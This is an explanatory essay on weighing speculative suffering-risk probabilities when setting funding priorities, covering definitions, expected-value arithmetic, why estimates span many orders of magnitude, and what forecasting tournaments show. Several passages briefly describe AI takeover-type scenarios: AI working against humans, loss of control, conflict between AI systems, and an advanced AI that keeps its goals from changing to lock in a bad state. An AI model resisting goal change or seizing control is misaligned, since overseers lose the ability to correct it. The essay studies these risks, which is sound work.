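# Using Speculative Suffering-Risk Probabilities to Set Priorities

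## Suffering risks and the funder's decision

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible future development that would bring severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. People who study these risks reason that a civilization able to settle other planets, or to create minds inside computers, could contain far more beings than have ever lived, and that some of those beings might have terrible lives. No such catastrophe has happened, so any probability assigned to one is a judgement rather than a frequency drawn from past cases. That judgement still matters to funders, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous amount of suffering can exceed the suffering any charity could prevent today.

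Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires an s-risk to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It therefore excludes factory farming, although the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023). Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) notes that writers on the subject generally include mixed futures, which contain many fortunate lives as well as vast severe suffering. Some authors set a different threshold, which is one reason their estimates disagree.

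Suffering risks overlap with existential risks but are not the same. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to ruin, drastically and permanently, its chances of developing in a desirable way. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists three other kinds of existential catastrophe: humanity may stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a dismally flawed form, or reach maturity in good shape and then ruin its prospects.

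David Althaus and Lukas Gloor distinguish suffering catastrophes from existential catastrophes with an example in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). In their example, a future already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy make up one in ten billion of the total. Civilization keeps nearly all of its potential, so the event is not an existential catastrophe. But 10^25 is roughly a million billion times the number of people now alive, so the event is clearly a suffering catastrophe. Althaus and Gloor grant that some potential is wasted in a weak sense, since the 10^25 could have been happy too.

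If humanity died out suddenly and left no sentient life behind, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a suffering catastrophe. Other scenarios would be both. *S-risks*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a permanent totalitarian dictatorship that learns to settle space.

A funder who pays to prevent extinction is therefore not necessarily paying to prevent suffering. Althaus and Gloor compare working to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets over all the futures that survival makes possible. A few tickets lead to utopias, others to great happiness with some serious suffering, and the worst to unprecedented suffering. The lottery becomes less attractive as the buyer gives more weight to suffering.

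### Incidental, agential and natural risks

Baumann's typology sorts suffering risks by how the suffering would come about.

- An **incidental** risk is a side effect of someone pursuing another goal. A future civilization might run huge numbers of detailed simulations to predict how others will behave, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer. Nobody involved would want the suffering. They would be indifferent to it, or unwilling to pay for avoiding it.
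- An **agential** risk comes from an agent who means to do harm. A sadistic ruler with far more powerful technology than any past dictator is the simplest case.
- A **natural** risk needs no powerful agent at all. If life on many planets resembles wild animal life on Earth, with its hunger, disease and predation, the total suffering could be astronomical. (If people carried wildlife to those planets themselves, the risk would count as incidental.)

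Baumann considers natural risks the least worrying of these, because there is no sign of alien life and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear. He also calls his examples informed guesses that together might cover only a small fraction of the risk, and compares this to medieval scholars' inability to anticipate the atomic bomb. This seriously limits any probability estimate, because an estimate for one described scenario leaves out the risks nobody has thought of, and an overall estimate has to include them without any description to go on.

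### How funders compare causes

Cause prioritization means comparing whole problem areas to decide which should get money and effort first. *Strategic Cause Selection*, by the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, names three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others. Tractability is whether more money would produce significant progress. The funder gives the example of lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but drew only about $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding before 2024. There was also good evidence that action works. After researchers found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the authorities stepped in, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

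It is possible to define these criteria so that they multiply. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* does so, calling importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". In simplified form:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

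The middle terms cancel, leaving the quantity a funder cares about. The last factor, neglectedness, varies enormously between causes. An extra $1 million adds at least 1% to the budget for fighting factory farming, which is under $100 million a year, but about 0.0003% to the $300 billion budget for global health.

Suffering risks score very well on scale and neglectedness. Their scale is vast by definition, and 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on the problem. The difficulty is tractability, which 80,000 Hours describes as typically the hardest factor to score for any cause, since it requires a forecast while the others mostly require measurement. For suffering risks, the forecast concerns events that may be centuries away.

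The comparison uses forecasts to calculate expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of preventing 1,000 years of severe suffering and a 90% chance of preventing none. Its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 years of suffering prevented. 80,000 Hours likewise gives a 10% chance of solving an entire problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction, though it grants that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally.

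The relevant probability for a programme against a catastrophe is the amount by which the programme changes the catastrophe's probability, which is usually far smaller than the probability itself. Bostrom shows that even a small change can be worth a lot when the stakes are large. He estimates that Earth alone could still support 10^16 or more human lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth at least 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

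### The premises behind the priority

DiGiovanni finds that arguments for putting suffering risks first generally rest on three premises:

1. **Concern for the long-term future.** Altruists should focus on influencing the long-term future, because most of the beings they could affect live there and because it is feasible to help those beings predictably.
2. **Priority for intense suffering.** Reducing the expected amount of intense suffering is a fundamental moral responsibility and belongs among the top long-term priorities.
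3. **Focus on worst cases.** The most effective way to reduce that suffering is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

Concern for the long-term future rests partly on the moral claim that future beings count, which no probability could settle. But the claim that people today can predictably help them needs a probability that an action taken now will still have its intended effect much later, even though unforeseen events could cancel or reverse it. DiGiovanni responds by looking for persistent states, conditions that the world could enter fairly soon and then not leave for a very long time. If one such state is less prone to catastrophe than another, a funder only has to predict whether an action will make the world more likely to enter the safer one in the near term. This shortens the forecast, but someone still has to know which state is safer, and DiGiovanni concedes that this may be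 very hard to tell.

Whether to prioritize intense suffering is mainly a question of values. Suffering-focused views are moral views that give reducing suffering special priority over other goods. Knutsson and Vinding (2024) stress in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* that these views come in degrees. On a strong version, reducing suffering is the only moral obligation. On a weaker one, happiness also counts, but reducing suffering generally matters more. In DiGiovanni's example, one person would accept one extra case of kidney stones in the world in exchange for a thousand extra experiences of falling in love, and another person would refuse. The second person has the more suffering-focused view.

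The more weight someone gives to suffering, the less this premise depends on probability. Someone who holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh severe suffering needs no forecast to rank the two. Baumann (2020) explains in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* why the forecast matters for everyone else. If the future will probably contain little suffering, only people with strongly suffering-focused views have reason to make suffering their main concern, but if a moral catastrophe is likely, people with a much wider range of moral views do too.

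The case for focusing on worst cases depends on their probability. Baumann models three futures: one free of severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with suffering on an astronomical scale. Focusing on worst cases assumes that the step from today's level to the astronomical level is so much bigger than the step from today's level to zero that preventing it comes first, even after allowing for its lower probability. Suppose the astronomical future contains a million times as much suffering as today's level. Work against it then has the higher expected value unless spending the same money on it would change the odds of that future about a million times less than spending it on ordinary suffering would change the odds of ending that suffering, and whether this is so is an empirical question.

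DiGiovanni acknowledges that the premise assumes the worst cases are not too unlikely to matter in practice. The lack of direct evidence for such catastrophes suggests a low probability, as does the fact that most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. However, technological progress could make space settlement feasible and increase the harm that a powerful agent can do. DiGiovanni adds that nobody has argued that suffering risks are highly probable. Together, these points suggest that the probability is above zero but do very little to show whether it is one in ten or one in a million.

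### An example funder

Decision theorists often reduce this kind of problem to a choice between two options. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares a "sure thing", which saves one life for certain, with a "long shot", which tries to prevent an existential catastrophe and has a very small probability *p* of making an astronomically large number *a* of future lives possible. If *a* × *p* is greater than 1, the long shot has the higher expected value. A real funder would also have to decide without knowing *p*.

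A hypothetical funder has $10 million and three programmes to choose from, each of which could use all of it. **Every figure in this example is invented.** The unit is one year of severe suffering for one being.

The *present-day programme* brings pain relief to patients who now go without it. It spares 10^6 years of severe suffering, almost for certain.

The *targeted programme* works against one modelled pathway to disaster, such as a destructive conflict between advanced AI systems. The disaster would involve 10^20 years of severe suffering. The funder's advisers give estimates of its probability that range from 10^-6 (one in a million) to 10^-1 (one in ten). Their estimates of the removable share, the fraction of that probability that $10 million could eliminate, range from 10^-12 to 10^-7.

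The *broad programme* works on conditions that affect many pathways, for example by supporting stable political institutions that make compromise easier. Part of its appeal is that it might help against disasters nobody has modelled. It therefore has no single catastrophe probability or scale to multiply, so the example assigns it no expected value.

For the targeted programme, the catastrophe probability times the removable share gives the difference made, and multiplying that by 10^20 gives the expected number of years spared.

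| Catastrophe probability | Removable share | Difference made | Expected years spared | Higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 10^-12 | 10^-18 | 10^2 | Present-day, by a factor of 10^4 |
| 10^-3 | 10^-11 | 10^-14 | 10^6 | Tie |
| 10^-6 | 10^-7 | 10^-13 | 10^7 | Targeted, by a factor of 10 |
| 10^-1 | 10^-12 | 10^-13 | 10^7 | Targeted, by a factor of 10 |
| 10^-1 | 10^-7 | 10^-8 | 10^12 | Targeted, by a factor of 10^6 |

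The targeted programme's expected benefit ranges from a hundred to a trillion years of severe suffering averted. It equals the present-day programme's benefit of 10^6 years when the difference made is 10^6 ÷ 10^20 = 10^-14. The funder does more expected good by relieving pain now if the difference made is below this threshold, and by working on the catastrophe if it is above. Both benefits are measured in years of severe suffering, so holding a stronger or weaker suffering-focused view does not move the threshold.

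Even if the probability of catastrophe is only one in a million, the targeted programme is better when the removable share is at the top of its range. It is also better when the removable share is at the bottom of its range and the probability is at the top. The present-day programme is better only when the two numbers are jointly low enough. Counting the orders of magnitude on each side of 10^-14 doesn't give the odds that the targeted programme is better, because nothing in the example makes each order of magnitude equally likely.

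Even in the most favourable row, the funder's $10 million lowers the probability of the catastrophe only from 10% to 9.999999%. No experiment could detect a change that small, yet its expected value is a million times that of the pain relief. Some philosophers take results like this as a sign of fanaticism, the view that any sure benefit is worth less than some vaster benefit with an arbitrarily small probability. The funder's more immediate difficulty is that the advisers' estimates of the catastrophe probability alone differ by a factor of 100,000.

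## Why estimates differ by many orders of magnitude

Two of the example funder's advisers could agree completely about what the future might hold and still report probabilities hundreds of times apart, because they are estimating the probabilities of different events. So the funder has to ask which event each adviser means before asking how they reached their number.

### Which event the probability describes

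The original definition of a suffering risk sets an absolute threshold of far more suffering than Earth has contained so far. A large enough civilization passes it almost automatically. Suppose 10^25 people live across the galaxy and one in 100 billion of them gets a headache each year. That makes 10^14 headaches a year, about a thousand for every human who has ever lived, and over billions of years they could add up to more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Most people would still call this civilization a utopia. Requiring severe suffering rules out the headaches, but if the same fraction of people were tortured instead, the future would meet the definition even though nearly everyone in it lived well.

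The alternative is a relative threshold. DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes suffering that is significant relative to the long-term future as a whole. A stricter version counts an event only if its suffering is significant relative to all the suffering one expects in the future.

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Both advisers accept the following forecast, in which any expanding civilization contains 10^35 beings.

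| Future | Probability | Beings who suffer severely |
|---|---|---|
| No large-scale expansion | 60% | Too few to matter here |
| Expansion, one being in ten billion suffers severely | 39.9% | 10^25 |
| Expansion, one being in ten suffers severely | 0.1% | 10^34 |

Both expanding futures count under the absolute threshold, so the probability of a suffering catastrophe is 40%. To apply the relative threshold, the advisers first need the expected number of sufferers, which is 0.399 × 10^25 + 0.001 × 10^34, or about 10^31. The mostly happy future contains only a millionth of that number, so it no longer counts, and the probability drops to 0.1%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 400 even though they rest on the same facts.

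Under the relative threshold, the reported probability can also rise when an adviser becomes more optimistic. If the adviser became convinced that the worst future was impossible, and moved its 0.1% to the mostly happy one, the expected number of sufferers would fall to 4 × 10^24. The mostly happy future would then exceed the expectation and count again, raising the reported probability from 0.1% back to 40%.

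Time limits and conditions cause similar confusion. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk in 2020, warns that it is often hard to tell exactly what people are estimating. In one entry, the AI researcher Rohin Shah put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by working against humans at about 5%. His figure was about 10% without extra work by people concerned with the long-term future, and about 70% if AI capabilities were to jump suddenly. Quoting one of these figures without its condition could cause an error of as much as a factor of fourteen.

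### The factors behind an estimate

Once the event is defined, an adviser estimating how much severe suffering to expect has to multiply at least six quantities: the chance that civilization survives and expands, how many minds it then contains, what share of them can suffer, what share of those suffer severely, how intense the suffering is, and how long it lasts. Some of these quantities are supported by much better evidence than others.

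Published estimates of the chance of **surviving** this century differ by only about a factor of two. In Aird's database, the philosopher William MacAskill puts existential risk this century at 1%, the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at about one in six over a hundred years, and the astronomer Martin Rees gives present civilization no better than even odds of reaching 2100. Space **expansion**, by contrast, has no track record. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think space settlement is not too unlikely if humanity survives, but they also note that interstellar travel looks so difficult that any civilization capable of it will probably be very unlike ours.

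The **number of minds** is far less certain. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) collects other philosophers' figures for how many lives different regions could support per century: about 10^10 for Earth, 10^19 for the solar system and 10^25 for the Milky Way. These figures span fifteen orders of magnitude, and they are estimates of capacity rather than forecasts of how many people will live.

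The **share able to suffer** is close to one if the minds are human. For other minds, it depends on unresolved questions about consciousness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, which estimated an 80% probability that cows are conscious. For digital minds, DiGiovanni says only that some theories of consciousness would allow them to suffer and that the matter is controversial. If those theories are wrong, digital minds would not suffer, however many existed.

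Present-day evidence on the **share who do suffer** points in opposite directions for humans and farmed animals. Most people report being fairly content with their lives, but 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that Brauner and Grosse-Holz think probably make their lives not worth living. At the low end, Althaus and Gloor's paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which one being in ten billion is unhappy. The plausible shares therefore span about ten orders of magnitude.

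There is no agreed unit for the intensity of experience. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, but only part of that supports conscious experience, and only part of that supports experience at its most intense. Brauner and Grosse-Holz infer that minds designed for intense experience might produce it orders of magnitude more efficiently than human brains do. Even comparisons between existing animals are uncertain. In their rough model of a future in which today's mix of humans and animals spreads through space, total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number.

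The last factor is **duration**. The figures in Thorstad's collection range from 10^4 centuries on Earth to 10^11 centuries in the Milky Way, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. The evidence behind them includes about 10,000 years of civilization and 200 years of industry.

### What happens when the factors multiply

A simplified calculation shows how quickly these uncertainties build up. Suppose the uncertainty in each of the six factors follows a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one order of magnitude. About 90% of the probability then lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so each factor's 90% range is about 3.3 orders of magnitude wide.

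Multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. When independent quantities add, the squares of their standard deviations add as well, so

combined standard deviation = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √6 ≈ 2.45 orders of magnitude

The 90% range is then 2 × 1.645 × 2.45, or about eight orders of magnitude wide. An adviser whose middle estimate is 10^15 years of severe suffering would have to report a range from about 10^11 to 10^19. Adding the widths of the six separate ranges would give almost twenty orders, but the total could only vary that much if all six factors tended to be extreme in the same direction at the same time.

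In practice, some factors are more uncertain than others. If an adviser treats the fifteen orders of magnitude between Earth's capacity and the galaxy's as a 90% range for the number of minds, that factor alone has a standard deviation of about 4.6 orders. Combining it with five factors that each have a standard deviation of one order widens the 90% range only to 16.7 orders, so years of research on those five would barely narrow the estimate.

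The calculation also assumes that every factor can vary freely in both directions, but three of the six are probabilities or shares and cannot exceed one. If survival has a middle estimate of 50% and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the bell curve puts a 38% chance on survival being more than 100% likely, which is impossible. Cutting off the impossible part leaves a distribution that can extend far below the middle estimate but only slightly above it. If several factors are like this, a single low one lowers the product and the others cannot rise enough to make up for it. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, modelled order-of-magnitude uncertainty about AI risk and found that it pulled the overall distribution towards the low-risk end, though the effect of such a lopsided spread on the average is a separate matter. And if digital minds cannot suffer, one factor is exactly zero,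 which is lower than any number of orders of magnitude below the middle estimate.

The six factors are probably not independent either. A civilization spread over many stars would contain more minds and be harder to destroy, so size and duration probably rise together. If every pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation would be √21, or about 4.6 orders of magnitude, and the 90% range would widen from eight orders to fifteen. Other correlations may be negative, which would narrow the range. Thorstad points out that the expected number of catastrophes and the number of future lives at stake are strongly inversely correlated, because risky futures contain fewer lives, so estimating the two separately and multiplying them is likely to give the wrong answer. A civilization coordinated enough to settle the galaxy may also be better at preventing suffering. If two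 of the six factors offset each other perfectly, the range would be about 6.6 orders.

### Many pathways or many conditions

Estimates also differ because some advisers start from the ways a catastrophe could happen, while others start from the things that must all go wrong for it to happen.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* takes the former approach. If researchers found tomorrow that digital minds were impossible, the risks from industrial animal farming or from authoritarian control would remain. Avoiding catastrophe means avoiding it on every pathway. With ten independent pathways, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is

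1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

A sceptic might answer that each disaster needs a whole chain of conditions. Humanity has to survive, settle space, create vast numbers of minds, make them able to suffer, and then fail to protect them. If each of five conditions has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the probability is

0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

These two answers are almost four orders of magnitude apart, but they don't contradict each other. Each pathway is usually a chain of conditions. Ten pathways that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000 give a total of about 1 in 10,000. The total can't exceed the sum of the pathways' probabilities, so listing ten times as many equally likely pathways raises it by at most one order of magnitude. Adding one more condition with a 10% probability to each chain cancels that increase.

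Both calculations also fail when the parts depend on each other. Suppose all ten pathways require space settlement, which has a 10% chance, and each then has a 10% chance of leading to disaster. Each pathway still has a probability of 1%, but the combined risk is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^10), or 6.5%. If settlement had only a 2% chance and each pathway then had a 50% chance, the combined risk would be about 2%. Dependence affects chains even more. If meeting the first condition raised each of the other four from 10% to 50%, the probability would be 0.1 × 0.5^4, about 0.6%, or 625 times the sceptic's figure.

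The Center for Reducing Suffering concedes that nobody can calculate the precise probability of a suffering risk, and argues only that it is too high to neglect. Counting pathways gives this claim some support, but the result depends on assigning each pathway a 1% probability, which the count does not justify.

### Corrections to the scale

Estimates of scale differ even more than estimates of probability. Multiplying the capacities and durations in Thorstad's collection gives totals ranging from 10^14 future lives on Earth to 10^36 in the Milky Way. Thorstad argues that such figures mislead people about the value of preventing extinction, and he makes three corrections. The corrections matter here because estimates of the scale of a suffering catastrophe usually rely on the same figures.

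His correction for **cumulative risk** concerns Bostrom's calculation of the value of reducing existential risk by 10^-8. That calculation assumes that humanity could last a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For this chance to reach even 10^-8, the risk per century has to be below roughly two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk estimate the current risk per century at 15–20%, about 100,000 times higher. A tiny change in total risk can thus require an enormous change in the risk of each century, and people alive today have little control over most of those centuries.

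The correction for **background risk** allows for all the other ways in which the future might be cut short. If each century could hold *v* lives, the expected number of future lives over *N* centuries is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ... + (1 − r)^N]

When *N* is large, this is about v × (1 − r) ÷ r, and the assumed duration hardly matters. Thorstad's results for three scenarios follow.

| Scenario | No background risk | 20% risk per century | 1% | 0.1% |
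|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar system | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

Even a risk of one in a thousand per century removes eight orders of magnitude from the galactic figure.

The two corrections compound. Thorstad applies them to an earlier estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. On the most favourable assumptions, the original estimate was 12.5 cents per year of life saved. A background risk of 20% per century raises the cost to $50, and if the programme also lowers risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250.

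Thorstad's third correction is for **population dynamics**, because a place may never hold as many people as it could. Fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 and is already below replacement level in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, on present trends, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. He also considers a much more optimistic case, in which humanity spreads to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. If settlers need a thousand years to develop each new colony before moving on, expansion slows to about one two-hundredth of the speed of light. Because that is twenty times slower, the settled region at any given date has a volume 8,000 times smaller.

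Some of these corrections apply to suffering risks better than others. Human fertility matters for a scenario such as a galactic dictatorship with human subjects, but it has little bearing on the number of farmed animals or digital minds, which depends on what their makers want. Thorstad also leaves digital lives out of his population estimates. The correction for background risk applies better, because a catastrophe must last a long time to reach a vast scale, and something might end it in any century. The example funder's targeted programme concerns a disaster of 10^20 years of severe suffering. Suppose that figure stands for 10^12 beings who suffer for 100 million years. If the catastrophe had a 1% chance of ending in each century, it would last about 100 centuries on average, and the expected scale would be only 10^16 years. To match the pain-relief programme, the targeted programme would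 then have to lower the probability of the disaster by 10^-10 instead of 10^-14.

However, the risk may not be constant. Existential risk might be high now but later fall permanently, which would restore much of the lost scale. There is a specific reason to expect something similar for suffering catastrophes. In a guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni writes that an advanced AI that outcompeted its rivals would generally have an incentive to keep its goals from changing, which could keep a bad state in place for a very long time. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends this type of model to cover more complex patterns of risk, effects that persist for different lengths of time and value that grows. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* treats each century as equally valuable, and a reader commenting on it objected that later centuries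 might be worth more than 10^9 times as much as this one. That objection applies to models that start from today's population, but not to the Milky Way row above, which assumes a full galaxy from the first century.

### Why very bad futures might be rare

Even a vast civilization produces vast suffering only if something causes it, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that the worst causes are improbable. They begin by comparing what future agents will want for others with what we would want after careful reflection. Those agents' preferences could be *parallel* to ours, so that they value what we value; *orthogonal*, so that they care about things to which we are indifferent; or *anti-parallel*, so that they value exactly what we consider harmful. There are so many possible preferences that values which drift away from ours will almost certainly become orthogonal rather than anti-parallel.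 An AI that wants only to make paperclips, for example, has no particular dislike of flourishing lives.

If human values persist, Brauner and Grosse-Holz still expect kindness to outweigh cruelty. Most people would prefer others to be happy, all else being equal, and far fewer want others in general to suffer. Societies ban many ways of hurting people but do not ban helping them. The authors think most of the suffering humans cause today comes from indifference or laziness, though they admit this is hard to quantify.

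Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that minds built specifically to suffer would produce far more suffering per unit of energy than minds built for work that happen to suffer. But they think only sadists or agents carrying out threats would have a reason to build such minds, and they expect threats to absorb few resources because everyone loses from uncooperative behaviour. In a future run by selfish or indifferent agents, they argue, most resources would go to things that are neither good nor bad. Even slight concern for sentient workers might lead their makers to prevent most of their suffering, if this didn't reduce productivity much.

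All this makes deliberate, optimized suffering look unlikely, but it does much less to rule out suffering as a side effect. Factory farming, for example, did not require anybody to want animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that some of the most discussed suffering risks are of this kind. They also suggest that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, which would be bad for any animals that settlers took with them. In a civilization of 10^35 beings, neglecting one in ten billion is enough to pass the absolute threshold. An adviser could therefore accept their whole argument and still give a suffering catastrophe a high probability by the absolute definition and a very low one by the relative definition.

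### Some published probabilities

Few people have put a number on the probability of suffering risks. DiGiovanni writes only that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. In an online discussion, one participant suggested that a suffering catastrophe might be a million times worse than an existential catastrophe without being a million times less likely. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with a guess that it was about 100 times less likely, and that the available ways of preventing it were perhaps ten times less effective. His reasons resemble those of Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Of the scenarios under discussion, only conflict made much sense to him as a cause, and he doubted that the scenarios would lead to optimized suffering. He agreed that suffering risks would be the main concern if they were a million times worse, but he did not accept that ratio.

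Christiano's figure is a ratio, so turning it into a probability requires an estimate of existential risk, and he did not give one or specify a period. The discussion was largely about AI, for which Aird's database records these estimates from 2020:

- James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05%. He considered only one pathway, leaving out misuse and competition between AI systems, and wrote that nobody should take his figures very seriously.
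- Toby Ord put it at about 10%. He reasoned that there was a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and then a 20% chance of losing control of the future.
- Buck Shlegeris put the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 50%.

All three estimates predate today's AI systems, so they are useful as a record of disagreement, not as current forecasts. Dividing them by 100 gives a probability for a suffering catastrophe of 1 in 200,000 using Fodor's figure, 1 in 1,000 using Ord's and 1 in 200 using Shlegeris's. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, even though all three use the same guess about the relative likelihood of suffering risks. Christiano himself put little weight on such numbers. When he estimated in 2019 that failing to align AI would reduce the future's expected value by about 10%, he called his figures "very made up" and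 said he would give different ones if asked again.

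## How far a stated probability can be trusted

Christiano's remark that he would give different figures if asked again casts doubt on every estimate of this kind. A stated probability is informative if the person giving it tends to assign higher numbers to events that happen than to events that don't. Weather forecasters can check this against thousands of past forecasts, but nobody can do so for a catastrophe that has never occurred. A researcher would need about 3,000 comparable cases in which nothing went wrong to rule out a probability of 1 in 1,000 or higher with 95% confidence.

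The evidence is therefore indirect. Most of it concerns human extinction, which is at least easier to define than a suffering catastrophe.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament to estimate the risks facing humanity. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, usually two years or less. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages and lasted about four months. Participants first made forecasts in private and then exchanged arguments in teams. The organizers paid cash prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

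The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main medians. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives the AI figures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
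| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI, before discussion | 6% | 0.5% |
| Extinction caused by AI, after discussion | 3% | 0.38% |

Discussion roughly halved the gap on AI, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. But a funder who multiplies probability by scale needs the ratio between the forecasts, which fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger puts little weight even on this convergence. The statistical test behind it treats the forecasts as independent, and news during the tournament may have reassured the experts more than any argument did.

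Forecasters who shared their evidence for four months ended up further apart than ideal reasoners would have. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the forecasters looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

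Neither group was a neutral sample. Commenters on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement is particularly interested in extinction risk. The experts' higher estimates may therefore partly reflect who was willing to spend months on the subject. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so an estimate for one risk may partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is.

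The institute later gave more time to a smaller group of 22 people, about 11 from each side of the AI debate. The two sides put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, yet they hardly converged. The researchers also looked for a question that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the dispute. The answer to the best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

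A longer time horizon made much more difference. When the researchers asked about the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. This question also covered a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, so the horizon may not explain the whole change. Still, much of the 250-fold disagreement seems to have been about when AI would be dangerous rather than whether it would be. Advisers on suffering risks, which may lie centuries away, could easily mistake a disagreement about timing for one about whether the risk is real.

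### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute) scored the forecasts on these questions and found that experts and superforecasters had performed about equally well. Both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

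The forecasters expected some technologies to advance more slowly than they did, and others to advance faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

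The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk were all close to zero. Experts did better on AI progress, giving the actual results on four benchmarks an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. That is some reason to listen to experts about the speed of AI development, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can be right about how fast a technology will improve and wrong about how dangerous it will be.

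### Forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is one of very few people who have recorded numerical forecasts and then waited decades to score them. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after 2022 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

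Specialists averaged 0.034 when forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and non-specialists averaged 0.057 (lower is better). The specialists also beat a rule that assigned every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists had no advantage on changes to national borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with time. Long-range forecasts can therefore be better than guesswork in some subjects.

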